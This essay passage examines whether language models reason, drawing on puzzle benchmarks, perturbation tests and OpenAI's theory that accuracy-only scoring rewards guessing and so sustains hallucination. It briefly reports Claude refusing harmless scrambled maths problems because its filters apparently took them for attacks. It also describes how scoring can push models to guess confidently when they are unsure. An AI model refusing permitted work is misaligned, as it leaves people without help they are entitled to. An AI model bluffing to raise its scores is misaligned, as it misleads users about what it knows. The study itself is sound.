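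The preprint extends the argument to inference, claiming that because valid reasoning preserves truth, a model has to ascertain that it is raining before it can conclude from "if it rains, the path will be wet" and "it is raining" that the path will be wet. This confuses validity with soundness. Lean applies modus ponens to any premises it is given, true or false, and a person can work out what would follow from a claim she rejects. An inability to represent truth might explain the made-up premise about amoxicillin, but it wouldn't explain the morphine argument, whose premises are both true.

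Some of the evidence that models lack propositions comes from attempts to correct their answers. In one case the preprint describes, researchers changed a model's answer for the capital of Namibia from "Namibia" to "Windhoek", and the model became less likely to answer "Moscow" for Russia. This suggests that the model doesn't store the two facts separately. Yet the preprint also accepts that models do represent simple propositions, spread over many vectors (lists of numbers). Its argument is then that the representations are entangled, which is a weaker claim than that they don't exist. Researchers can also test by experiment whether models represent truth internally.

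Its remedy is to give each atomic proposition its own vector. "Atomic" is used as in Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, where the truth of one atomic proposition never depends on the truth of another. The preprint says that the vectors in a language model are already mutually independent, but they can't all be linearly independent, because a space with $d$ dimensions can have at most $d$ linearly independent vectors. GPT-3 (2020) had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and only 12,288 dimensions, and there are far more propositions than tokens.

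Independent propositions are also hard to find. For example, "this tablet contains exactly 10 mg" rules out "this tablet contains exactly 100 mg". Wittgenstein himself noticed in 1929 that statements of degree exclude one another, and he soon gave up on atomic propositions. The preprint expresses the hope that large models might revive the search. But if the propositions were independent, none would imply any other, so a model could use them as premises but would still need some way to reason from them.

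The preprint also rejects David Chalmers's suggestion that models may have beliefs because good prediction might require them. It appeals to Donald Davidson's principle that we can interpret a speaker only if we assume that most of what they say is true, and argues that models hallucinate too much for us to interpret them this way. This argument holds only if models are wrong on a massive scale, and the preprint doesn't estimate how often they are wrong.

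### Definitions that mention causes

The preprint calls for models to have more formal structure, and most of the philosophers in this debate offer definitions of reasoning. The philosophers' arguments exclude only a purely formal definition, one that a person could apply just by looking at the statements in an argument and the rules that connect them. Boghossian's definition and McHugh and Way's distinction both use the word "because", and a list of statements doesn't show what caused what.

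A definition that mentions causes has its own difficulty, which Boghossian illustrates with an example from Alvin Plantinga. A man sees Aline, believes he sees her, drops his coffee in surprise and comes to believe his shirt is stained. His belief about Aline helped cause his belief about the shirt, but he didn't infer one from the other. The premises have to cause the conclusion "in the right way", and Boghossian admits that the taking condition doesn't explain what that way is, because the taking also has to cause the conclusion in that way.

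People can investigate particular cases without a general answer. Nisbett and Wilson compared students who had memorised the pair "ocean–moon" with students who hadn't, and found that the pair affected the students' answers. Researchers can similarly change a premise given to a language model and see whether its conclusion changes.

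## The view that correct results matter more than a definition

Some people judge language models by their results. They hold that a system that reliably solves new, hard problems reasons in every sense that counts, and that people can check its results however it produced them. By the same logic, a correct proof is still correct if a mathematician found it in a dream. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that his company wants models that "solve problems that matter" and speed up science.

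### A disproof that people could read

The best-known example when he said this was the unit distance problem. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and squashing the square into two equilateral triangles gives five. For large $n$, Erdős showed that a suitably scaled grid gives a number of pairs that grows slightly faster than $n$, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. If $u(n)$ is the largest possible number of pairs, the conjecture is that for every $\varepsilon > 0$,

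$$u(n) \le n^{1+\varepsilon} \quad \text{for all sufficiently large } n$$

Disproving the conjecture requires a fixed $\varepsilon$ and arrangements of more and more points that keep exceeding the bound. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI did this in a single attempt. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). The proof was written for people to read, unlike the later proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came as Lean code. When Quanta Magazine asked whether the model had used Lean to check itself, Bubeck said that it reasons as a human would, and "when humans reason, we don't use Lean".

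OpenAI didn't publish the model's chain of thought, only a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. This doesn't matter to someone who cares about results, because the proof contains everything a mathematician needs to judge it. The model can't have memorised the proof, since nobody had one. So language models can produce correct arguments, not only ones that look right. Even Subbarao Kambhampati said of the result that "we are in wondrous times", though he compares chains of thought to mumbling that jogs the memory.

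The view is about systems that solve problems reliably, though, and one proof doesn't establish how often a model succeeds. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with solving longstanding open problems, including the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks. But companies that announce such successes seldom list the problems their models failed to solve.

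### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Unlike a proof, most answers don't show what supports them. If a model answers "yes" when asked whether lorazepam is a benzodiazepine, it could have recalled this, guessed, or inferred it from the fact that lorazepam is unsafe with alcohol. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta that people want "the right answer for the right reason" so that they can trust these systems.

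Her own group found cases where the reasons seemed wrong. They gave models, including OpenAI's o3, a set of visual analogy puzzles, in which the solver must work out a change from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. The models scored well, but the rules they gave for their answers often relied on surface-level shortcuts. Suppose the intended rule is to keep the topmost shape, which is red in every example. A model that keeps the red shape will answer correctly until a puzzle has a blue shape at the top. The stated rules are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model may not have used the rule it gave. Changing the colours would be a better test.

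Tal Linzen of New York University and Google gave Quanta a version of Mitchell's worry that doesn't depend on the word "reasoning". He wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably. Bubeck could accept that. Both sides care about reliability, but they disagree about whether success on the problems people have tried is good evidence of success on the next ones.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, argued that correct final answers are not enough to judge a model's reasoning. The researchers used four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules. They tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 25 attempts at each difficulty level, and a program checked every move.

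| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move $n$ disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | $2^n - 1$ | From 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers along a line | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ | Around 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry $n$ actors and their agents, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless their own is there | 11 for 3 pairs | Mostly from 3 pairs |
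| Blocks World | Restack blocks into a given order | Depends on the stacks | Between 4 and 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1, depending on how the software picked tokens |

Beyond these points, accuracy fell to almost zero. Near them, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of room left. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping didn't help. By Lawrence and Maasch's standard, a model that breaks a rule it has just been given lacks process validity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make 100 correct moves with ten disks, but with twelve it went wrong before move 50. It almost always solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed the 11-move river puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suspect the web contains few examples of larger river puzzles. If so, these models depended on having seen similar solutions.

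Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, blamed the experiment instead. The clearest error was in the River Crossing puzzle, which has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Apple's program had therefore marked models as failing when they didn't solve an impossible puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those cases, but they point out that most models already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

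A newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better when *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested it only on solvable versions of the puzzle. It reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. Despite its size, this version has a simple solution in which one pair stays in the boat and ferries the others across a pair at a time, repeating the same pattern for about 200 moves. The model struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where there are far fewer ways to succeed.

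Lawsen also argued that the tower answers were too long for the models to write out. But at about ten tokens a move, the eight-disk solution takes some 2,550 tokens, and the models could write up to 64,000. Lawsen accepted that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that the models chose to stop, citing one that wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early would leave an incomplete but correct list of moves, whereas in the eight-disk puzzle the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for a few moves at a time, Gemini 2.5 Pro still began to fail at around eight disks.

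Lawsen's other experiment asked several models for a program that solves the fifteen-disk tower, and in a small number of trials they nearly always wrote a correct one. Such programs are common in textbooks, so the models may have remembered it, but a sensible person who needed 32,767 moves would also write a program. Even *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a commentary in Communications of the ACM that sides with Apple, concedes that many people fail with eight disks and that this is why we have computers. Shojaee and colleagues reply that tools make a model more helpful without improving its reasoning. They and Lawsen are therefore measuring different things, and someone who only wants the tower moved has no reason to forbid the program.

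### Small errors over many steps

A sudden collapse in accuracy is weaker evidence against reasoning than it seems. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that a model that follows an algorithm should get worse gradually, while one that relies on rough patterns should get worse abruptly. They tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. Accuracy dropped abruptly, often by more than 50%, which they take as a sign of brittle heuristics.

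But their own formula for the tower undermines the hypothesis. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, it completes the $n$-disk tower with probability

$$p^{\,2^n - 1}$$

For $p = 0.99$ this is 73% with five disks, 28% with seven and 8% with eight. A model that follows the right algorithm but gets one move in a hundred wrong will therefore seem to collapse, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. Better evidence comes from Utsho and colleagues, who found that gains on one kind of puzzle didn't carry over to others.

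Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, developed the idea of accumulating slips into a theory. When a model works through a long run of similar tokens, it has to attend to the right few at each step. They propose that small errors in attention add up over the task, and that the model outputs a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. Treating each token's error as independent, as the formula above treats moves, fitted their data badly. Their own formula has two parameters, a noise rate $r$ and the number of directions in which errors can go. With two directions, it reduces to

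$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(r c^2)}$$

where $a$ is accuracy and $c$ is the length of the task. If $r$ is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. Across eight tasks, such as reversing lists, and about 200,000 prompts to DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models, the general formula mostly fitted well, though it failed completely in one case.

So a model can have the right method and still fail suddenly on long tasks. Whether it was reasoning until then depends on how exact we require reasoning to be. But accumulated noise is a poor explanation for the river puzzle, because eleven moves leave little room for errors to add up.

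### Newer models

Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were "wrong" because they came from a quirk in the training of now-obsolete models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. The 2025 collapse points therefore no longer mark the limits of what OpenAI's models can do.

GPT-5 still had something like it. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gave it 21 kinds of logic puzzle at four levels of difficulty, with five puzzles of each kind per level. On Tents, Light Up, Keen and Dominosa, it solved all five normal puzzles of each kind and none of the hard ones. Its average output on Dominosa also fell from about 40,000 tokens to 22,000 as the puzzles got harder, as Apple had found with earlier models, but its output on Keen nearly tripled. Contrary to what its other scores would suggest, GPT-5 solved four of five hard Solo puzzles (a kind of sudoku)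 and none of the easy ones.

GPT-5.5 has had trouble with ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game based on reflection, in which GPT-5.5 noticed the mirror effect but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger and Pong instead of using it. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to settle confidently on a single wrong theory.

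Some of these failures also came from the test set-up. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by changing two settings, so that the model kept its earlier reasoning between moves and condensed it when it grew too long. The model then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first under the official set-up. This substantially supports judging models by results, but it also means that a poor result doesn't by itself show that a model lacks the ability being tested.

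### Changing the form of a problem

Another way to test reliability is to disguise a problem that a model can already solve. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, count the loss of good performance under minor changes as a failure. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, altered the text of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways, including reversing the order of words, mixing two problems together, and writing the text in a grid to be read up and down the columns. The mathematics stayed the same, and the prompt explained how to undo each change that needed decoding.

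| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B (thinking version) | 47% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 52% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 53% |

Claude's drop came mostly from refusals. Golikov and colleagues guess that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attack. The smaller open models did badly partly because they couldn't unscramble the text, which is a different skill from mathematics. A second experiment avoided this confusion by giving models several ordinary problems in one prompt and grading only the last. All the open models, which ranged from 7 to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate as more problems preceded the graded one. The leading commercial models held up better.

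These results undercut any general claim that language models only match the surface of a problem, because GPT-5.4's performance fell very little when the surface changed almost beyond recognition. But a 7-billion-parameter model can't be expected to handle such changes as well, even though both models do well on the original problems.

In September 2026, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues used invented languages to challenge the surface-matching claim in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. The claim is often called "stochastic parrot", after a 2021 paper that described language models as stitching together text without regard to meaning. They wrote instructions whose correct answers would be very unlikely given only which pieces of text tend to occur together. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen with and without a chain of thought, and collected 50 outputs per model for each task.

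In one set of tasks, the models wrote stories from three kinds of prompt. The first asked for a story in ordinary English. The second also asked for ordinary English but listed letter pairs that are rare in it. The third described the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models merely echoed their prompts, the second and third would give similar results. For GPT-4o, the median share of rare pairs was zero with the first prompt, 0.2% with the second and 57% with the third, so the instructions about the pairs mattered far more than their presence.

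In a harder task, models translated sentences into a language where the correct translations shared no characters with the prompt, and some outputs matched the answer key exactly. Searches of eight large collections of training text found no sign that the models had seen the tasks before. Llama, the only model not further trained to follow instructions, gave the weakest results. In the story task, its results in the second and third conditions weren't reliably different.

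This is good evidence that the models used the content of the instructions. Models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, would probably do better, but one model's success is enough for the argument. But the evidence refutes only a narrow claim. Following an unusual instruction is different from working out what follows from two premises, and Zimmerman and colleagues say they aren't trying to show that models are general reasoners.

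### What the scores measure

People who rely on results usually use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a scoring rule. In a 2025 review of 445 benchmarks for language models, Andrew Bean and colleagues found that more than half had a contested definition of what they were meant to measure, or no definition. Slightly less than half came with no argument or evidence that they measured what they were meant to. Branford and Kraft summarise the review in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) and conclude that many benchmarks are largely useless or misleading.

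Someone who only wants to know whether a model can solve AIME problems doesn't need a theory of reasoning, because the score answers that question. But when a company reports the same score as a measure of "reasoning", it suggests that the model will also do well on tasks nobody tested. Then even someone who cares mainly about correct results needs a definition. The score can also mislead if the model has already seen the questions. Branford and Kraft note that OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and had only a verbal agreement not to train its o3 model on it. The unit distance proof is better evidence than a FrontierMath score because anyone with the mathematical training can read it.

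Definitions can also be too broad. Song and colleagues define a reasoning failure as a response that departs significantly from expected "logical coherence, contextual relevance, or factual correctness". If a chatbot gave the wrong meaning for PGGB, its answer would count as a reasoning failure, although it made no inference. A benchmark built on this definition couldn't distinguish the amoxicillin argument, which has a made-up premise, from the morphine argument, which has a bad inference.

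Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, proposes a procedure borrowed from psychology. A nomological network is a theory of how an ability relates to particular tasks and to other abilities. Researchers would have to:

1. Write down the network before designing any test. In the leading theory of human abilities, reasoning covers tasks such as continuing sequences and judging syllogisms, and goes with good working memory.
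2. Build a benchmark for each task, check that its questions are representative and that models haven't seen them, and compare it with other benchmarks for the same task.
3. Combine the task scores into a reasoning score and see how it correlates with other scores across many models. It should rise with working memory, for example, and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.
4. Where the results conflict with the theory, revise the benchmarks or the network.

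This would be much better than choosing a name for a test and hoping it fits. But it is still a theory of human abilities, as Freiesleben acknowledges, and some studies have already found models with high reasoning scores and very poor working memory. It also concerns averages, so a model could satisfy every correlation and still write the lorazepam argument. The correlations would not help a reader judge whether that argument's conclusion follows.

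### Where people can check the answer

How well the outcome view works depends on how hard the results are to check. Suppose a model solves some problem only 1% of the time, and a program can always tell whether a solution is correct. If the attempts are independent, 500 of them have a better than 99% chance of including a success. The program will find it, and how the model came up with it hardly matters. Much of programming and formal mathematics is close to this, although tests can miss bugs. Mitchell's example was AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Scientists don't understand the associations it makes, but they use it because those associations seem to work. The unit distance proof was harder to check, since it took experts' time, but they could do it once for everybody.

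Medical advice is different because a patient can't run it through a checker. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman with chest pain that she probably has a strained muscle and needn't go to hospital. She needs the advice so that she doesn't have to wait and see what happens. Recovering wouldn't show that the advice was good, since the pain could have come from a heart problem that happened to pass. She can rely only on the chatbot's argument, which she may not be able to judge.

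A defender of the outcome view could answer that patients trust doctors because of their record and seldom ask for a theory of diagnosis. Researchers could likewise compare a model's advice with what happened to thousands of patients. I think this is the best reply available, and a good enough record would justify using the model. But the record has to come from cases like hers, because success can fade quickly when the cases change, as it did with Apple's puzzles and the scrambled AIME problems. And if the model is right 95% of the time, she still doesn't know whether she is in the other 5%, especially if its training rewarded guessing over admitting doubt.

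Legal advice falls in between. A lawyer can quickly look up whether a case the model cited exists, which catches the crudest fabrications. But to check whether the case supports the model's conclusion, she has to read and think about it, which is most of the work she wanted the model to save her.

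## The view that hallucination can be explained without defining reasoning

In a 2026 *Nature* paper (DOI 10.1038/s41586-026-10549-w), Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that training rewards guessing. Their explanation of hallucination has two parts. Learning to predict text gives a model a tendency to make things up, even if the text contains no errors. Tests that count only right answers then discourage developers from removing that tendency. Neither part depends on what reasoning is. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which announced an earlier version of the paper, lists the idea that hallucinations are "a mysterious glitch" as a common misconception.

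### Facts that no rule predicts

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) introduced the theory. One of its examples is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working as intended. But a program that writes whole sentences of this kind will nearly always write false ones, because no rule determines who ate what. Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary. They call a fact like 572 < 120523 systematic, since a model that has learned the rule for comparing numbers can get it right without having seen that comparison before.

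Kalai and Vempala's result covers only arbitrary facts. They hold that there is no statistical reason for a model to get systematic facts wrong, and they note that people often class such mistakes as reasoning or arithmetic errors instead of hallucinations. The result therefore doesn't cover the bad inference in the morphine argument. The *Nature* version covers errors of any kind, so it could in principle apply to arguments too.

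### Turning a model into a classifier

Kalai and colleagues divide a set of plausible texts into $E$, the texts that contain an error, and $V$, the texts that don't. They call the texts in $V$ "valid", by which they mean error-free, not logically valid. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a text $x$ in the training data and $\hat{p}(x)$ the probability that the trained model gives it. They assume that the training data contains no errors, so $p$ gives all its probability to $V$. The model's error rate, $\text{err}$, is the total probability that $\hat{p}$ gives to $E$.

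Now consider what looks like an easier task, which is to read a text and judge whether it contains an error. Half of the test consists of texts drawn from the training distribution, and half consists of errors picked uniformly at random from $E$. Any language model can take this test, because it already gives every text a probability. The rule is to accept a text if $\hat{p}(x) > 1/|E|$ and reject it otherwise. If $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the fraction of the test that this rule gets wrong, then

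$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat{p}(T) - p(T)|,$$

where $T$ is the set of texts above the threshold.

The proof deals separately with the two ways of misclassifying a text. An error that the rule accepts makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model writes it with probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice as much. These errors therefore add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to its misclassification rate.

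Suppose instead that the rule rejects error-free texts, which means they fall below the threshold. Twice their share of the test equals the share of the training data below the threshold. The total probability the model puts there differs from that share by only $\delta$. Little of that probability can go to error-free texts, because there are only $|V|$ of them and each gets at most $1/|E|$. The rest must go to errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

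A birthday makes this concrete. Suppose a model has never come across a certain woman's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date falls just below it. The rule rejects them all. It is right about the wrong dates and wrong about the true one, so it misclassifies half of the test. Nothing lies above the threshold, so $\delta = 0$, and the bound is

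$$2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{364} \approx 0.997.$$

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 0.997. If the model had learned the birthday, it would classify every date correctly and the bound would be uninformative.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a short talk about the work, Vempala (2025) summed up the theorem as saying that a model that can't distinguish errors from error-free text will hallucinate. He then pointed out that this can't be quite right, since such a model could avoid errors by answering "I don't know" to everything. The term $\delta$ accounts for this case. If people in the training data always state the woman's birthday, "I don't know" has a probability of 0 in the data and 1 in the model, so $\delta = 1$ and the bound drops below zero.

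### Why prediction leads to calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. The theorem requires much less, because it compares only the total probability above the threshold in the model with the total in the training data.

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, pushes these totals together. To see why, multiply the model's probability for every text above the threshold by a number $s$, then rescale so that the probabilities still add up to 1. The training loss, which is the average of $-\log \hat{p}(x)$ over the training data, becomes

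$$L(s) = -p(T)\log s + \log\big(s\,\hat{p}(T) + 1 - \hat{p}(T)\big) + \text{constant}.$$

The slope of the loss at $s = 1$ is $\hat{p}(T) - p(T)$, and its absolute value is $\delta$. If $\delta$ isn't zero, raising or lowering $s$ slightly would reduce the loss, so the model hasn't reached a minimum. This assumes the model is flexible enough to make that adjustment, which is reasonable for a large network.

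Pretraining requires a model to match the distribution of text, so a model that always abstained would fail at this task. Later training can change this because the model no longer has to match that distribution. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. In Vempala's view, later training could in principle eliminate hallucination.

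### Facts that appear once

The theorem is more useful when someone can estimate how often a model will face a question it can't answer. Alan Turing found a way to do this from the data alone. Any item in a sample could have arrived last, and it would then have been new only if it appeared nowhere else in the sample. The fraction of items that appear exactly once is therefore a good estimate of the probability that the next item will be new.

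Kalai and colleagues apply this to birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. For example, in a dataset of 100 birthday statements, Einstein's birthday might appear 60 times, ten other people's twice each, and twenty more people's once each. The singleton rate is 20/100, so about one in five further statements would be about someone not yet in the data. A calibrated model gives a date in those cases as often as people do in the training data, and the date is almost always wrong.

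The 20% is a share of statements. The share of people is 65% in this example, because 20 of the 31 people appear only once. The resulting error rate is based on the assumption that questions come up about as often as they do in the training data. Users who ask mainly about obscure people can expect more errors than the singleton rate suggests.

The exact result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

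$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate, $N$ is the number of training examples and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the bound is about 18%. The proof in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues uses the fact that the answer to a question that never appeared in training had no influence on the model. We can therefore imagine choosing that answer at random after training, so no classifier can do better than chance on it.

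The supplement also shows that the bound is almost as high as it could be. A program can memorise every answer it has seen, guess at random on the rest, and abstain at the same rate as in the training data. Such a program is calibrated, and its error rate is barely above the singleton rate.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link by controlling how often facts appeared. They trained next-word predictors, which look only at the previous word, on 10,000 film records giving an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. This is consistent with the theory because calibration got worse at the same time. They also fine-tuned language models on short biographies. Repeating as little as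 5% of the training examples, which makes a model overconfident about them, reduced hallucination by up to 40%.

That is good evidence for the part of the theory that sounds least likely, that worse calibration can mean fewer hallucinations. But Miao and Kearns studied only factual details, such as a film's director or a person's year of birth, so their results aren't evidence about inference.

Made-up references are harder to explain with the singleton result. Publishers and authors advertise their work, so most titles appear many times in the training data, yet invented articles and court cases are among the best-known hallucinations. The result gives only a minimum error rate, so a higher rate doesn't contradict it, but the excess needs another cause. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

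### Why tests reward guessing

Pretraining explains where the errors come from but not why they persist despite years of effort to remove them. Kalai and colleagues attribute this persistence to how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with no information about a person's birthday has one chance in 365 of scoring by naming a date and no chance by abstaining. Under this scoring, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unlikely the guess is to be right. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and on the tenth it seemed to score lower than an answer with factual errors. Developers choose models and training methods partly by these scores.

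Suppose that a wrong answer costs $L$ points instead. A model with confidence $c$ in its answer then expects to score

$$c - L(1 - c)$$

by giving it, and 0 by abstaining. At 60% confidence and a penalty of 3, answering scores $0.6 - 3 \times 0.4 = -0.6$ on average, so the model should abstain. With a penalty of 1, answering scores $+0.2$, so it should answer. In general, answering pays only when $c$ exceeds $L/(1+L)$, which is 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

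Penalising wrong answers is an old idea that some school examinations have used. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should include the penalty, an approach they call an open rubric. No single penalty suits every use, since making up what an acronym stands for does less harm than making up the capacity of a lift. If the penalty isn't stated, any level of caution will score badly under some scoring system. Stating it allows the same model to answer more readily in some tests than in others.

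They tried this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with four leading models of early 2026. They scored each model with and without a simple precaution, in which the model answers twice, judges whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Each cell below gives the average score without the precaution, then with it.

| Model | Rubric not stated, no penalty | Rubric not stated, penalty 1 | Rubric stated, no penalty | Rubric stated, penalty 1 |
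|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The precaution lowers every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column. The error rate is the difference between the first two columns. With the precaution, GPT-5's errors fall from 44% to 14% of the questions, while its correct answers fall from 49% to 42%. Most users would probably welcome that trade, but a ranking by accuracy would penalize it.

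With the rubric stated, the precaution raises every score. Only the results with a penalty support the argument about abstention, because the precaution was different at zero penalty. Abstaining is pointless without a penalty, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. Stating a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's ordinary score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, so the models did adjust, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the precaution and would have done better by answering nothing.

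The experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage a method that works. But the experiment involved no retraining, so it doesn't show that models would hallucinate much less if developers changed their tests.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

A different mathematical argument seems to show that no model can avoid hallucination. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, suppose that a computable function gives the one correct output for every prompt. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gives at least one prompt a different output. Their proof uses Georg Cantor's technique of diagonalisation. They list all the models and all the questions, and define the correct answer to each question as something other than the corresponding model's answer.

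| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **Yes** | No | No |
| Model B | Yes | **Yes** | No |
| Model C | No | No | **No** |
| Correct answer | No | No | Yes |

Given a list of models, one can choose the correct answers to a series of questions so that model A is wrong about question 1, model B about question 2, and so on. The list can be infinite and include every stage of every model's training. If an answer can be text of any length, there are infinitely many possible answers, so one can choose a correct answer to question $n$ that differs from what each of the first $n$ models outputs. Every model is then wrong about infinitely many questions. As long as a program can generate the list of models, a program can also compute these correct answers.

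The proof is valid, but the answers it counts as correct are strange, because they depend on the models' outputs. Xu and colleagues also list more natural problems, two of which concern inference. One is whether a conclusion follows in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Unless P = NP, a model that always answers in time bounded by some power of the question's length must sometimes get this wrong. The other is whether a conclusion follows in first-order logic. Church and Turing showed that no program can always decide this.

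OpenAI replies that models can abstain from answering. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that preceded the *Nature* article, describes a program with a database of answers and a calculator. The program answers questions such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "3 + 8", and responds "I don't know" to anything else, so it never hallucinates. OpenAI adds that it can be easier for a small model than a large one to recognize its limits. A model with no ability in Māori can decline every question in the language, but one with a little ability has to work out how confident to be.

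The same reply applies to logic. A program could search for both a proof and a counterexample, answer only if it found one, and stop after an hour. It would never be wrong about whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Church and Turing's result means that it must sometimes leave a question unanswered, however long the time limit.

Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers will never hallucinate, although by their formal definition "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever it isn't the correct output. They maintain that a model that answers any question it hasn't seen will hallucinate "in some formal world". This is true only in the sense that a calculator that answers 11 to "3 + 8" hallucinates in a world where the correct output is 12. So the two sides disagree mostly about what to call a hallucination, and settling that requires a definition of hallucination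 rather than of reasoning.

### Which arguments count as errors

Kalai and colleagues take the division between $E$ and $V$ as given and say that this lets them "side-step these definitional tangles". Similarly, one can study programs that tell cats from dogs without deciding how to classify a photograph of both. Taking the division as given causes no problem for birthdays, because a birth certificate shows which dates are wrong. Arguments are different, because whether the four drug arguments fall into $E$ or $V$ depends on the standard.

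| Argument | If a false statement makes it an error | If a conclusion that doesn't follow makes it an error | If being unsound makes it an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diazepam | Error-free | Error-free | Error-free |
| Amoxicillin | Error | Error-free | Error |
| Lorazepam | Error-free | Error | Error |
| Morphine | Error | Error | Error |

The theorem has the same form under all three standards, but it bounds a different error rate under each. For hallucinations, Kalai and colleagues put a text in $E$ if it contains a falsehood. Unless the word "so" counts as a separate claim, the lorazepam argument is error-free by this standard, and the theory does not cover it.

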